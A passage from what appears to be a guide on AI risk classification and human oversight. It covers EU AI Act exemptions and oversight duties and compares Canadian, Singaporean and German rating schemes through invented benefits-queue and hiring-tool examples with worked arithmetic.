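Because of this exclusion, the exemptions do not cover most decisions about people. A credit model evaluates an applicant's economic situation, so its provider cannot exempt it by calling the score preparatory. The tools that still qualify mainly handle documents, check finished work or supply general information.

A system may also profile the reviewer. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for unusual recruitment decisions loses its exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A bank that buys an AI tool to find careless loan officers could have the same problem. The tool might be exempt if it reported only the types of application on which completed decisions were inconsistent, but not if it graded individual officers for their annual appraisals. A spreadsheet of override rates is probably not an AI system, so the bank can still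 run the simpler tests of its reviewers without this problem.

### Who checks an exemption

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must record the system's intended purpose, why that purpose is on the list, which condition for exemption the system meets and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. In July 2026, the European Union reduced the information that providers must register but kept the registration requirement.

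National market surveillance authorities can ask for the provider's record, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. A bank or public body can look up the exemption in the database before buying the system, as the Commission recommends. An ethical assessor should also ask for the full record, because the Act's human oversight requirement does not apply to exempt systems either. If the provider was wrong about the exemption, the people affected may have neither a properly tested system nor a trained reviewer.

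### Marketing, new purposes and linked systems

Because a product's risk class depends on its intended purpose, a provider has a reason to make that purpose sound as harmless as possible. The draft guidelines address this most directly for products with many uses. If a provider presents a product as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

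A company might sell a general writing assistant whose terms of service forbid credit decisions, while its website features a bank that uses the assistant to rank loan applicants. Under the Commission's approach, the disclaimer would not keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, because the company is promoting the use it claims to exclude. To avoid that classification, the company would have to describe the limit clearly and concretely in all its material, including advertisements.

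The approach is sensible for this company but harder to apply to one that doesn't mention credit. If every foreseeable use counts as intended unless the provider excludes it, little remains of the Act's distinction between intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and almost any capable chatbot could be high-risk until its provider lists excluded uses.

A deployer can also change the purpose. Suppose the company excludes credit decisions everywhere, but a bank adapts the assistant to score loan applicants. Under Article 25, the bank takes on the duties of a provider because it has made the system high-risk. An organisation can also take on these duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how to apply these rules.

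The Omnibus changed what the original company owes the bank. The company is no longer the provider of the repurposed system, but it normally has to hand over documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the bank access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank would then have to design oversight for a model whose typical errors it may not know. In such a case, an assessor should treat the missing information as a serious obstacle to effective review, regardless of who is responsible under the contract.

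Splitting a system into harmless-looking parts does not exempt it either. Suppose one module extracts an applicant's income from her payslips, another compares it with other applicants' incomes, and a third writes the loan officer a summary headed "concerns". Each developer might call its module procedural or preparatory. The European Commission treats the modules as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. A tool that removes duplicate letters in the post room can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the assessment.

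For agents, an assessor has to follow the whole chain of actions from the request to the result. Even then, if a bank connects modules from three vendors, none of whom intended the combination, it may be unclear who the provider is. The bank is the most likely candidate because it chose the combined system's purpose.

### What oversight has to achieve

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

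- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It therefore does not require a human in the loop for every decision, and a human on the loop may be enough for some uses. The GDPR's separate restriction on solely automated decisions can still require more human involvement in an individual case.

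The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If each of two reviewers caught 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 36 per cent. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because both reviewers are likely to accept a face that closely resembles a suspect's.

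Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The logs may help an assessor work out override rates or time per case, depending on what the system records.

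The loan officer who needs her manager's signature to reverse a refusal would probably not have enough authority under Article 26. She also sees too little of the file to notice many of the system's errors. To comply, the provider would have to show her more of the file, and the bank would have to let her reverse refusals herself.

These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, especially the power to change an outcome and enough knowledge to judge when to do so. They do less to address a reviewer's attention and motives, since neither article sets a minimum time per case or deals with bonuses for speed. Asking reviewers to remain aware of automation bias is also a limited safeguard, because even training does not eliminate the bias.

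The articles also set no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. A bank could train its officers, give them full authority and install a stop button, and still find that they miss four errors in five. It might then have trouble arguing that its oversight was effective.

Some deployers will also have to describe their oversight measures in the fundamental rights impact assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they will have to use the Commission's template once it is final and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The authority will therefore get a description of the oversight, but not necessarily evidence that it works.

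### Oversight counts when the Commission changes the list

The Commission can add or modify uses in Annex III through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a new use to fall within one of the eight existing areas and to pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from systems already on the list.

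Under *Article 7 amendments to Annex III*, the Commission must compare the risks by considering, among other criteria, how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm. It must also consider how far people depend on the outcome, how much power the deployer has over them, and how easily anyone can correct or reverse the result. The same criteria apply when the Commission considers removing a use from the list.

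Oversight can therefore influence which uses are on the list, but not whether a particular system with a listed use is high-risk. These rules are compatible because the Commission considers a whole category of systems and can ask whether people can normally override them, while a provider that counted oversight when classifying one product would be relying on a promise about how its future customers will behave.

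However, the criterion refers to the *possibility* of override. The loan officer with 9,990 approvals had that possibility, although she needed her manager's signature to use it. If the Commission gave much weight to a power that reviewers rarely use, it could leave a dangerous use off the list for the same bad reason it rejects when it classifies a single system. It would do better to ask for evidence of how often reviewers in that category catch errors, although the criterion doesn't require this.

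### What the separation gains and loses

The main advantage of ignoring oversight when classifying a system is that adding a token reviewer can't lower its risk class. If a human signature could, vendors of credit models would add an approval button, and the banks that used it most carelessly would save the most money. The Act also avoids the circular result in which a system is rated low-risk because it has a reviewer, and the rating then justifies removing the reviewer.

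Classifying by purpose rather than by oversight is also practical. A vendor may sell one credit model to fifty banks, some of which read every file while others approve refusals in batches. The model needs one risk class before the first sale, and it would make little sense to base that class on the most or the least careful bank.

The drawback is that a careful bank and a careless bank get the same risk class. A defender of the Act can reply that the class is meant to trigger duties, not to measure the remaining risk, and that the careless bank will probably fail to meet those duties.

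This reply is sound in principle, but it depends on someone checking the oversight later. Of the systems listed in Annex III, outside bodies check only the biometric ones before sale, so providers of credit models judge for themselves whether their design allows effective oversight. Market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards, but by then people may already have lost loans or jobs.

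Because the Act classifies by purpose, the exact wording of its list also matters a great deal. Suppose the owner of a small company personally backs its loan, and the bank uses AI to assess his creditworthiness. The European Commission says this assessment is not high-risk under the credit entry, even though he is a natural person, because the company is the main beneficiary of the loan. He could still lose his business over a wrong refusal. Someone assessing ethical risk should grade the potential harm to him and record the legal class separately.

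### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product route. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Some press reports still give August 2026 for high-risk systems, probably because most of the Act's other rules started to apply then.

The European Union postponed the dates mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Providers that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply, so the delay leaves them less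 certain about what counts as adequate oversight.

The high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Commission's May draft gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, but the July amendment replaced that date with the new application dates.

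A private bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26, as long as the design stays essentially the same. Many providers update their models often, and a large enough update would make those duties apply. Until then, applicants would have to rely on other laws, including their right under the GDPR to challenge a solely automated refusal.

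## Rating systems that score purpose and oversight together

Under the EU AI Act, better human oversight does not change the class of a system whose software and purpose stay the same. Other rating systems consider oversight. In some, better oversight lowers the rating. In others, a higher rating means the organisation must provide more oversight. Canada's system does both, which can produce odd results.

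An invented example makes the systems easier to compare. A benefits agency receives 60,000 claims for housing support a year. Its software scores each claim for urgency and likely eligibility, and caseworkers decide the claims in order of score. Decisions come within a week at the top of the queue and after ten weeks at the bottom. Caseworkers make every final decision and can move a claim up the queue. But if the software puts someone who is about to be evicted near the bottom, she may lose her home before anyone opens her file. The agency knows that caseworkers move about 1 per cent of claims, but it has never checked how many urgent claims they miss.

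### Switches, ladders and matrices

Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, reviewed how organisations decide which AI systems need extra scrutiny. They judged each classification by whether it fits its purpose, whether non-experts can apply it easily, and whether it will stay usable as the technology changes. They found no approach that does well on all three.

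A **switch** sorts systems into two groups with a yes-or-no test. For example, the engineering association IEEE defines an AI system partly by whether it has some autonomy and can adapt to its context. A switch is easy to remember and apply, but it is crude. The benefits queue and an email filter that learns to recognise spam would both pass IEEE's test. A fixed rule that put every claim from certain districts at the bottom of the queue could do more harm than either, but it would fail the test because it doesn't adapt.

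A **ladder** ranks systems by risk and adds requirements at each level. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed five levels. Applications with negligible potential for harm need no special measures, and those with an untenable potential for harm face a partial or complete ban. The levels in between require transparency, approval before use and, near the top, a live connection through which regulators can monitor the system. A ladder stays useful as technology changes because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. However, an assessor must judge the risk in advance, usually without knowing the probabilities. One assessor might call the benefits queue's potential for harm "significant" (level 3) and another "serious" (level 4).

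A **matrix** describes a system along several dimensions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses the system's context, data, model, and task and output, and divides each further. This gives an assessor the most information and makes it easier to match a remedy to a problem. But it also takes the most time, the dimensions affect one another, and technical categories go out of date.

Mökander and colleagues point out that a switch, which sorts systems into two groups, is a ladder with two levels, and that a ladder, which ranks systems by risk, is a matrix with one dimension. Organisations also combine the three models. Any scheme that considers both purpose and oversight needs at least two dimensions. But officials need to know which requirements apply to a system, so most schemes then reduce the matrix to a ladder, which can put very different systems on the same level.

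### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. They fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publish the final results. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope even when an officer makes the final decision, so the benefits agency could not avoid the assessment by pointing to its caseworkers.

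Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. The answers to 65 risk questions add up to a *raw impact score* of at most 169 points. The last column gives invented scores for the benefits queue:

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Benefits queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged clients, legal authority | 22 | 12 |
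| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns in use | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | The decision and the field it belongs to | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment; duration and reversibility | 52 | 30 |
| Data | Personal information, security, bias and accuracy | 55 | 27 |
| **Total** | | **169** | **90** |

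In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada answers the questions about the decision and the system's role for a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefit. New information about claimants leads to about 300,000 recalculations a year. The model predicts whether each one would raise, lower or not change the claimant's benefit, so that the department can close the cases where it expects no change and officers can concentrate on the rest.

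The department used an older version of the questionnaire. The model got 1 point because the decision concerned social assistance, and 2 points because it only partly automated the decision, by supporting an officer. It got none for judgement or discretion, since the department answered that it exercised neither. The human role was therefore already a small part of the raw score. The department also rated the effects as reversible and brief, which added 1 point each. The total was 30 points, which put the model at the lowest of the four impact levels.

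The total can't be compared with the 90 points above, because the Secretariat has since changed the questions and the maximum score. Its team calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

A further 41 questions produce a *mitigation score* of at most 77 points. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways for clients to challenge a decision. If a department gets at least 80 per cent of the points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing:

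Current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80%

Current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% or more

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level, and the level determines what the department has to do. The last column below comes from the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Level | Score | Impact | Must a human make the final decision? |
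|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | No |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | No |
| III | 51–75% | High | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Yes |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the same division between Levels II and III. The draft also proposed that people take part in quality assurance at Levels I and II and be able to override the system.

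### Mitigation can move a system down a level

The benefits queue has 90 points out of 169, or 53.3 per cent, which is Level III. If its mitigation score is 60 out of 77, or 77.9 per cent, that is just too low for the deduction, so the queue stays at Level III and a human has to make the final decision.

The agency then gives caseworkers a button to override the queue and starts logging when they use it. In the version the employment department completed, an override earned 2 points and a log of overrides earned 1. If the agency gets the same 3 points, its mitigation score rises to 63, or 81.8 per cent. The current score falls to 0.85 × 90 = 76.5, which is 45.3 per cent of the maximum, so the queue is now at Level II.

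Adding human oversight has therefore moved the system to a level where the 2023 directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. The system also no longer needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official. The requirement to reassess a system when its function changes is a partial safeguard against this circularity. If the agency let the software decide claims by itself, it would have to complete a new assessment, which might return the system to Level III.

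The deduction changes the level only for systems just above a boundary. It moves a system from Level III to II if the raw score is between 87 and 99 points, and from IV to III if it is between 129 and 149. The queue, with 110 points, would stay at Level III because the deduction would leave it with 93.5 points, or 55.3 per cent of the maximum.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also states that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change the level. Only a new assessment can change it. But departments complete the questionnaire twice, so a measure they adopt after the first assessment can still lower the level in the second.

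### Using risk to choose the oversight

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* treats human oversight only as a result of the risk assessment, not as an input to it. The Personal Data Protection Commission and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, both government bodies, published its second edition in 2020. An organisation places a decision on a grid according to the probability and severity of harm, then chooses a human in the loop, a human over the loop (also called on the loop) or no human involvement.

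The grid aids judgement but does not set the answer for each square. Under the framework, organisations should also consider whether people can reverse the harm and whether human involvement is feasible. The framework's example is high-speed trading, where a human could not approve each decision in time.

Feasibility matters for the benefits queue too. A misplaced claim can cause severe harm, although most probably cause only a tolerable delay. A human in the loop would have to approve all 60,000 placements, and a caseworker who read each file carefully enough to do that might as well decide the claim. The agency would probably choose human-over-the-loop oversight, with caseworkers checking a sample from the bottom of the queue.

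Kandikatla and Radeljić use a more definite grid. One side is *model influence*, the weight of the system's output compared with other evidence. The other is *decision consequence*, which combines the severity of a wrong decision, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before it does harm:

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium-high | High |
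| **Medium influence** | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

They recommend a human in command for high risk, in the loop for medium to medium-high risk, and on the loop for low to medium risk. Medium risk therefore falls under two arrangements, and an organisation may be tempted to pick the cheaper one.

Their three worked examples are a bank's loan approvals (high risk), predictions of which students will drop out (medium-high) and the scheduling of patients' appointments (low to medium). The ratings are plausible, but some of the reasons for them aren't. They rate the consequence of a wrong loan decision as high because of financial losses, penalties, damage to the bank's reputation and breaches of fair-lending rules, most of which are harms to the bank. They rate the scheduling system's influence as medium because it makes no safety-critical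 decisions, but that is a reason to rate its consequence as low. Software that schedules patients automatically has a high influence on when they see a doctor, which would raise the rating to medium.

The benefits queue's rating depends heavily on how the assessor describes the software. An agency that treats it as a scheduler could copy the hospital example and get a low-medium rating, with a human on the loop. An assessor who asks whether people receive support before they lose their homes would probably rate both influence and consequence as high, and the scheme would then require a human in command.

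Kandikatla and Radeljić present oversight as a result of the rating, but oversight also affects the rating's inputs. If caseworkers gather their own evidence about urgency, the software has less influence. If they notice misplaced claims early, errors are easier to detect, which lowers the consequence rating. Unless the assessor first rates influence and consequences as if there were no caseworkers, the overall rating already includes some credit for their oversight.

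Matching higher risk with closer human control can also go wrong when events move too fast. Kandikatla and Radeljić want a human to confirm an autonomous vehicle's safety-critical manoeuvres, such as avoiding a collision, or to have strict authority over them, but a passenger cannot approve an emergency stop in half a second.

### Using people's freedom of action to set the rating

Two German schemes rate an application's *criticality*, which determines how much regulation it needs. Both start from how much control people have over the outcome.

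In 2019, the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig published a rating system with two dimensions. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel summarise these in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* as the potential harm to individuals and society, and the chance of repairing the harm or getting a new assessment after a wrong judgement. An AI system's position on both dimensions puts it in one of five classes, which range from no requirements, through inspection and transparency duties, to a ban. The Data Ethics Commission based its ladder on this scheme.

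Heesen and colleagues wrote "Criticality of AI systems in their respective contexts of application" (title translated) for the expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, in response to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They preferred case-by-case assessment to the proposal's list of high-risk uses. The first dimension they assess is the possible harm to human life and other legally protected interests. The probability of harm depends on how widely people use the system, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and whether a user can end or contain it. Connections to other systems make containment harder, because a wrong output can spread.

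The other dimension is people's freedom of action, which has seven parts:

- how far they depend on the result
- how vulnerable they are
- whether anyone can reverse the result
- what legal remedies they have
- whether they can opt out of the system or change its settings
- whether they understand enough to make a real choice
- whether they can go to another provider

Criticality is highest when the possible harm is great and people have little freedom of action. A wrong online order is a mild case, since the customer can send it back. The benefits queue rates high on almost every component of criticality. Claimants often have little else to live on and cannot apply to a competing agency. They also don't know their place in the queue, so they have no particular reason to complain until the delay has harmed them.

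Oversight is mainly an input in both German schemes. The ability to correct an outcome lowers the rating, so it matters whose ability is counted. Heesen and colleagues distinguish users, such as doctors, from the people a system affects, such as patients, and describe several of the freedoms as belonging to "users". At the benefits agency, the users are caseworkers, who can move a claim with one click, while the claimants cannot see the queue. An assessor who considers the caseworkers' freedom will rate the system as much less critical than one who considers the claimants'.

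Heesen and colleagues deliberately don't define fixed levels. They argue that the possible harms to society are too uncertain and that researchers and the public need to discuss the categories first. This is honest, but it gives officials no clear point at which a system needs approval.

### Why the benefits queue gets different ratings

| Scheme | Likely result for the queue | Oversight is |
|---|---|---|
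| Canada | Level III, or Level II after the deduction | An input and a consequence |
| Singapore | Severe but fairly unlikely harm; probably a human over the loop | A consequence |
| Krafft and Zweig | One of the upper classes, below a ban | An input, through the chance of correction |
| Heesen and colleagues | High criticality, with no fixed level | An input, through control and freedom of action |
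| Kandikatla and Radeljić | Low-medium to high, depending on the description | A consequence, though it also affects the inputs |

The EU's purpose-only test would probably make the queue high-risk whatever the caseworkers did, because the software evaluates people's eligibility for an essential benefit.

The schemes' ratings differ partly because they depend on different facts. Suppose the agency opens a telephone line, and anyone who calls about an eviction speaks to a caseworker the same day. Both German ratings should fall, since claimants could get a correction in time. Kandikatla and Radeljić's consequence rating might also fall, because callers would reveal errors before they did harm. In Canada the agency might gain a couple of mitigation points, but these would have no effect unless they took its mitigation score past the 80 per cent threshold.

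If the agency left the telephone line out but stopped combining data from several sources, its Canadian score would fall, although a misplaced claimant would be no better off. In the employment department's questionnaire, using multiple sources added 4 points, twice as many as partial automation. The other ratings would hardly change.

Assessors should be careful with statements like "the system is medium-risk", because "medium" could describe the harm a system does when nobody intervenes, the harm left after review, or the amount of supervision a regulator wants.

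### Arithmetic with labels

Kandikatla and Radeljić's grid is equivalent to adding scores for influence and consequence. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, every square with a total of 4 is "medium". These squares are high influence with low consequence, medium with medium, and low influence with high consequence. Risk managers often multiply such scores instead. The products for these squares are 3, 4 and 3, so multiplying ranks the medium-medium square above the other two.

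Because the labels are only ordinal, they don't determine how to combine influence and consequence into a score, or whether a step in one matters as much as a step in the other. Software that chooses the wording of reminder letters could have high influence and low consequence. Software that supplies one minor piece of evidence in a decision to remove a child from her parents could have low influence and high consequence. Adding and multiplying both give these two systems the same score, but few people would want to examine them equally closely.

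Canada's method has a related problem because a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A system that got the maximum for both its decision and its impact, and nothing anywhere else, would have 60 points, or 35.5 per cent. That is Level II, so no human would have to make the final decision. A real system would score some points elsewhere, but the example shows how little the worst possible effects on people count by themselves. Mantelero's objection to combined scores applies here, since a system's modest use of data doesn't compensate someone who loses her home.

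The 15 per cent deduction also treats the points as if they measured an amount of risk. A system with 150 points loses 22.5 of them, while a system with 50 loses only 7.5 for the same safeguards. There is no obvious reason why the same audit trail should remove three times as much risk from the more dangerous system. The threshold is also abrupt, since a system with 62 mitigation points gets the full deduction and one with 61 gets none.

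### Organisations rate themselves

Mökander and colleagues warn that people who rate their own systems have conflicting incentives. Executives who need to cut costs may not want many warnings, and a project manager may prefer to deal with a problem quietly rather than report it and risk losing the project.

Canada's instructions make this worse in one respect. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the benefits agency had not investigated how long the effects of a delay last, it would have to record the mildest answer. Losing 6 of the queue's 90 points this way would lower its score to 49.7 per cent and its rating to Level II.

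In its published self-assessment, the employment department explained three of its favourable ratings, on reversibility and duration, on rights, and on dignity and privacy, with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for other work. Those sentences describe the project's benefits but don't explain why a wrong prediction would do little harm. The department also answered that the model connects to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points, but also that the model's information stays in a closed system with no such connections, which added 1 mitigation point.

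The low rating may still be right. The model identifies cases with no change 90 per cent of the time, officers check some of them at random, and they recalculate a claim if the client asks. But the department says the worst case is that the model marks "no change" for someone who is owed a higher benefit, and she has little reason to ask for a recalculation if she doesn't know she is underpaid.

A system rated too low can also escape review by the people most likely to notice the error. The 2023 directive required outside experts to review systems at Level II and above, but not those at Level I.

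Organisations may also be sincerely wrong about their own oversight. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that most employers it asked thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed people were meaningfully involved. The evidence showed that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Those employers would have ticked "partial automation" and received a lower score than they should have.

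### Credit for oversight that nobody has measured

In the employment department's questionnaire, the override points depended on whether people could override the model and whether the department logged overrides, not on how many wrong outputs people corrected. Suppose the benefits software puts 1,200 urgent claims too low in the queue each year. The agency would receive the same 3 points whether caseworkers caught 5 per cent of these errors, leaving 1,140 people waiting, or 80 per cent, leaving 240.

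The Canadian consultation draft proposed that departments document overrides and use them to find and correct problems. This would help, but a record of overrides contains only the errors that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, an agency has to test its reviewers, for example by planting known errors in the outputs they review.

Schemes that treat oversight as a consequence avoid giving this credit, but they tend to assume that closer involvement works better. Suppose the benefits agency has 500 hours a year to check the queue. Caseworkers could approve all 60,000 placements at 30 seconds each, which would count as a human in the loop, or spend half an hour on each of 1,000 claims from the bottom of the queue, which is closer to a human on the loop. The agency would probably learn more from the sample about why the software misplaces people, and could then correct the software for everyone.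 But an organisation that strictly followed Kandikatla and Radeljić's scheme would have to choose the 30-second approvals if the rating were medium-high.

### A rough scale can still sort cases

Despite these problems, an agency with 300 AI systems cannot study each in depth, so it needs a way to decide where to begin. Mökander and colleagues argue that a ladder is meant to give practical guidance rather than exact boundaries between levels of risk. By that standard, a rating system is adequate if it separates the benefits queue from a tool that corrects spelling, even if nobody can justify the difference between scores of 53 and 49 per cent.

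Many ratings also stay the same despite scoring errors. If the benefits agency had another system with 60 points and no deduction, the score could be off by 15 points in either direction and the system would stay at Level II. The housing queue is sensitive to small changes because its score is close to a boundary. An assessor can find such systems by changing a few doubtful answers and checking whether the level changes, then examine them individually.

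A common questionnaire also makes it easier for outsiders to question a department's assessment. Without one, the employment department might have written only that its model was "low-risk and subject to human review". Because it had to answer set questions and publish the answers, outsiders can see the repeated explanations and the apparent contradiction, and ask about them.

This is a good defence of using scores to decide which systems to examine first, but it doesn't justify using them to remove a safeguard, because claimants would then be harmed by a mistake. The benefits agency could address this by publishing two results, Level III without credit for oversight and Level II with it. It would follow the Level III requirements, including a human final decision, at least until a test showed how many misplaced claims its caseworkers catch.

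## A worked assessment in hiring

In this invented example, a supermarket chain advertises 20 trainee manager jobs and receives 10,000 applications. It uses a tool it has bought to score each CV from 0 to 100 against the job description. The tool passes the 200 highest-scoring applications to a recruiter and emails a rejection to everyone else the same evening. The recruiter reads the 200 applications, interviews some of the applicants and makes the final choice. On the chain's risk form, a manager has written "low risk: a recruiter makes every hiring decision".

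The assessor first sets aside the recruiter's role and considers how a wrong score could harm an applicant. Of the 200 people on the shortlist, 20 get a job, so an applicant whom the tool wrongly leaves out loses roughly a one-in-ten chance of being hired. That loss is modest for someone who already has work but serious for someone who has been unemployed for a year. Applying to other supermarkets may not help if they use the same tool, and the rejection email doesn't give a reason, so the applicant can't easily dispute the decision. The tool might also mark down women, older people or disabled people. An assessor could reasonably grade the possible discrimination as high and the loss of income as medium.

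### The 9,800 files nobody opens

The manager's sentence is true of the 20 people the chain hires but not of the 9,800 it rejects by email, because the tool makes and carries out those rejections alone.

Rejecting a good applicant is not necessarily an error, since the shortlist has only 200 places. Suppose a careful panel read all 10,000 files and agreed on the 200 strongest applicants. The tool found 150 of them and gave the other 50 places to weaker ones. It therefore made 100 errors, half of them on each side of the cut-off:

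| Error | Number | Errors the recruiter sees | Errors she corrects | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker applicant on the shortlist | 50 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Stronger applicant rejected | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Both** | **100** | **50** | **40** | **40%** |

The combined catch rate of 40 per cent includes a rate of zero for wrongful rejections. The 40 errors the recruiter corrects would mostly have wasted some of the chain's interview time. She never receives the files of applicants who wrongly lost a chance at a job, so the harm to them is exactly what it would be without her. The assessor can establish this without planting test cases. Training the recruiter, giving her more time or letting her overrule the tool would not reduce that harm.

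She would also have trouble noticing a problem. Three-quarters of the applicants on the shortlist belong there, and she can reject most of the rest, so the tool probably seems to work well. If the shortlist has 75 women and 125 men, she can't tell whether that is suspicious unless someone tells her how many women applied.

### Three ways to redesign the process

If the recruiter takes six minutes to read each file, she needs 20 hours for the shortlist and 1,000 hours, or 25 full working weeks, for all 10,000 files.

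The chain could hold back the rejection emails while she reads 500 of the rejected files, which adds 50 hours. If she picks them at random, they will contain only two or three of the 50 wrongful rejections on average. She does better by reading the 300 files just below the cut-off and a random 200 from the remaining 9,500. Suppose 20 of the wrongly rejected applicants are among those 300. She reinstates 16 of them at her usual catch rate, and about half the time she finds one more in the random files, so about 33 wrongful rejections remain. She might also promote ten applicants whom the tool was right to reject, which would lead to some unnecessary interviews.

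Spending 20 hours on the random files can reveal failures that nobody expected. If the tool cannot read two-column CVs, it may score them near zero, far below the cut-off. A recruiter who finds one such CV can have the vendor correct the fault and rescore all the others. Finding nothing is much less informative, because even if 30 of the 9,500 files were wrongful rejections, a random 200 would contain none of them slightly more than half the time.

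Another option is to hide the score until the recruiter has recorded her own judgement of each shortlisted file. There is good reason to do this, since biased recommendations changed people's choices in the hiring experiments described earlier. Suppose it adds two minutes a file, or about seven hours, and cuts the number of weaker applicants she lets through from ten to five. It would not help the 50 people she never sees, and she would still know that every file she receives scored in the top 2 per cent. To keep her from knowing, the chain would have to mix unlabelled rejected files into the pile. Doing that with the 500 sampled files would take about 93 hours in total.

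The chain could also have the tool stop scoring applicants and instead copy their qualifications, previous jobs and licences into a standard layout. Recruiters would then read all 10,000 files. If the layout cuts the first reading to two minutes per file, they would need 333 hours, plus another 20 to read the 200 they choose in full. Suppose the recruiters overlook 10 per cent of the applicants who belong on the shortlist.

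| Design | Hours of reading | Stronger applicants wrongly kept off the shortlist | Weaker applicants still under consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bought | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Sample of 500 rejected files | 70 | About 33 | About 20 |
| Score hidden for the 200 | 27 | 50 | 5 |
| Tool only structures files | 353 | 20 | 4 |

The table leaves out strong applicants whom the recruiter reads about and turns down by mistake. It also depends on guesses that a real assessor would have to replace with measurements, especially the 10 per cent figure. The tool overlooked 50 of the 200 strongest applicants, or 25 per cent. Tired people reading 30 files an hour could easily overlook a larger share, and they would bring their own prejudices. If so, the 333 hours of reading would make the chain's shortlist less accurate.

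Sampling takes about three hours for each wrongly rejected applicant it recovers, and reading everything takes about eleven. A chain that won't pay for the full reading should at least sample. The ordinary and unlabelled samples recover the same applicants in this example, but the unlabelled one also tests whether the recruiter's decisions would match the tool's output if she hadn't seen it.

### What an impact ratio of 0.6 means

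Before the big vacancy, the chain tried the tool on a smaller one. It shortlisted 30 of 500 women and 50 of 500 men. The usual American measure of such a gap is the *impact ratio*, which divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group that did best:

Impact ratio for women = 6% ÷ 10% = 0.6

Under a guideline known as the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to shortlist 40 women to reach 0.8. On the big vacancy, with 5,000 applicants of each sex, it shortlists 75 women (1.5 per cent) and 125 men (2.5 per cent), so the ratio is 0.6 again.

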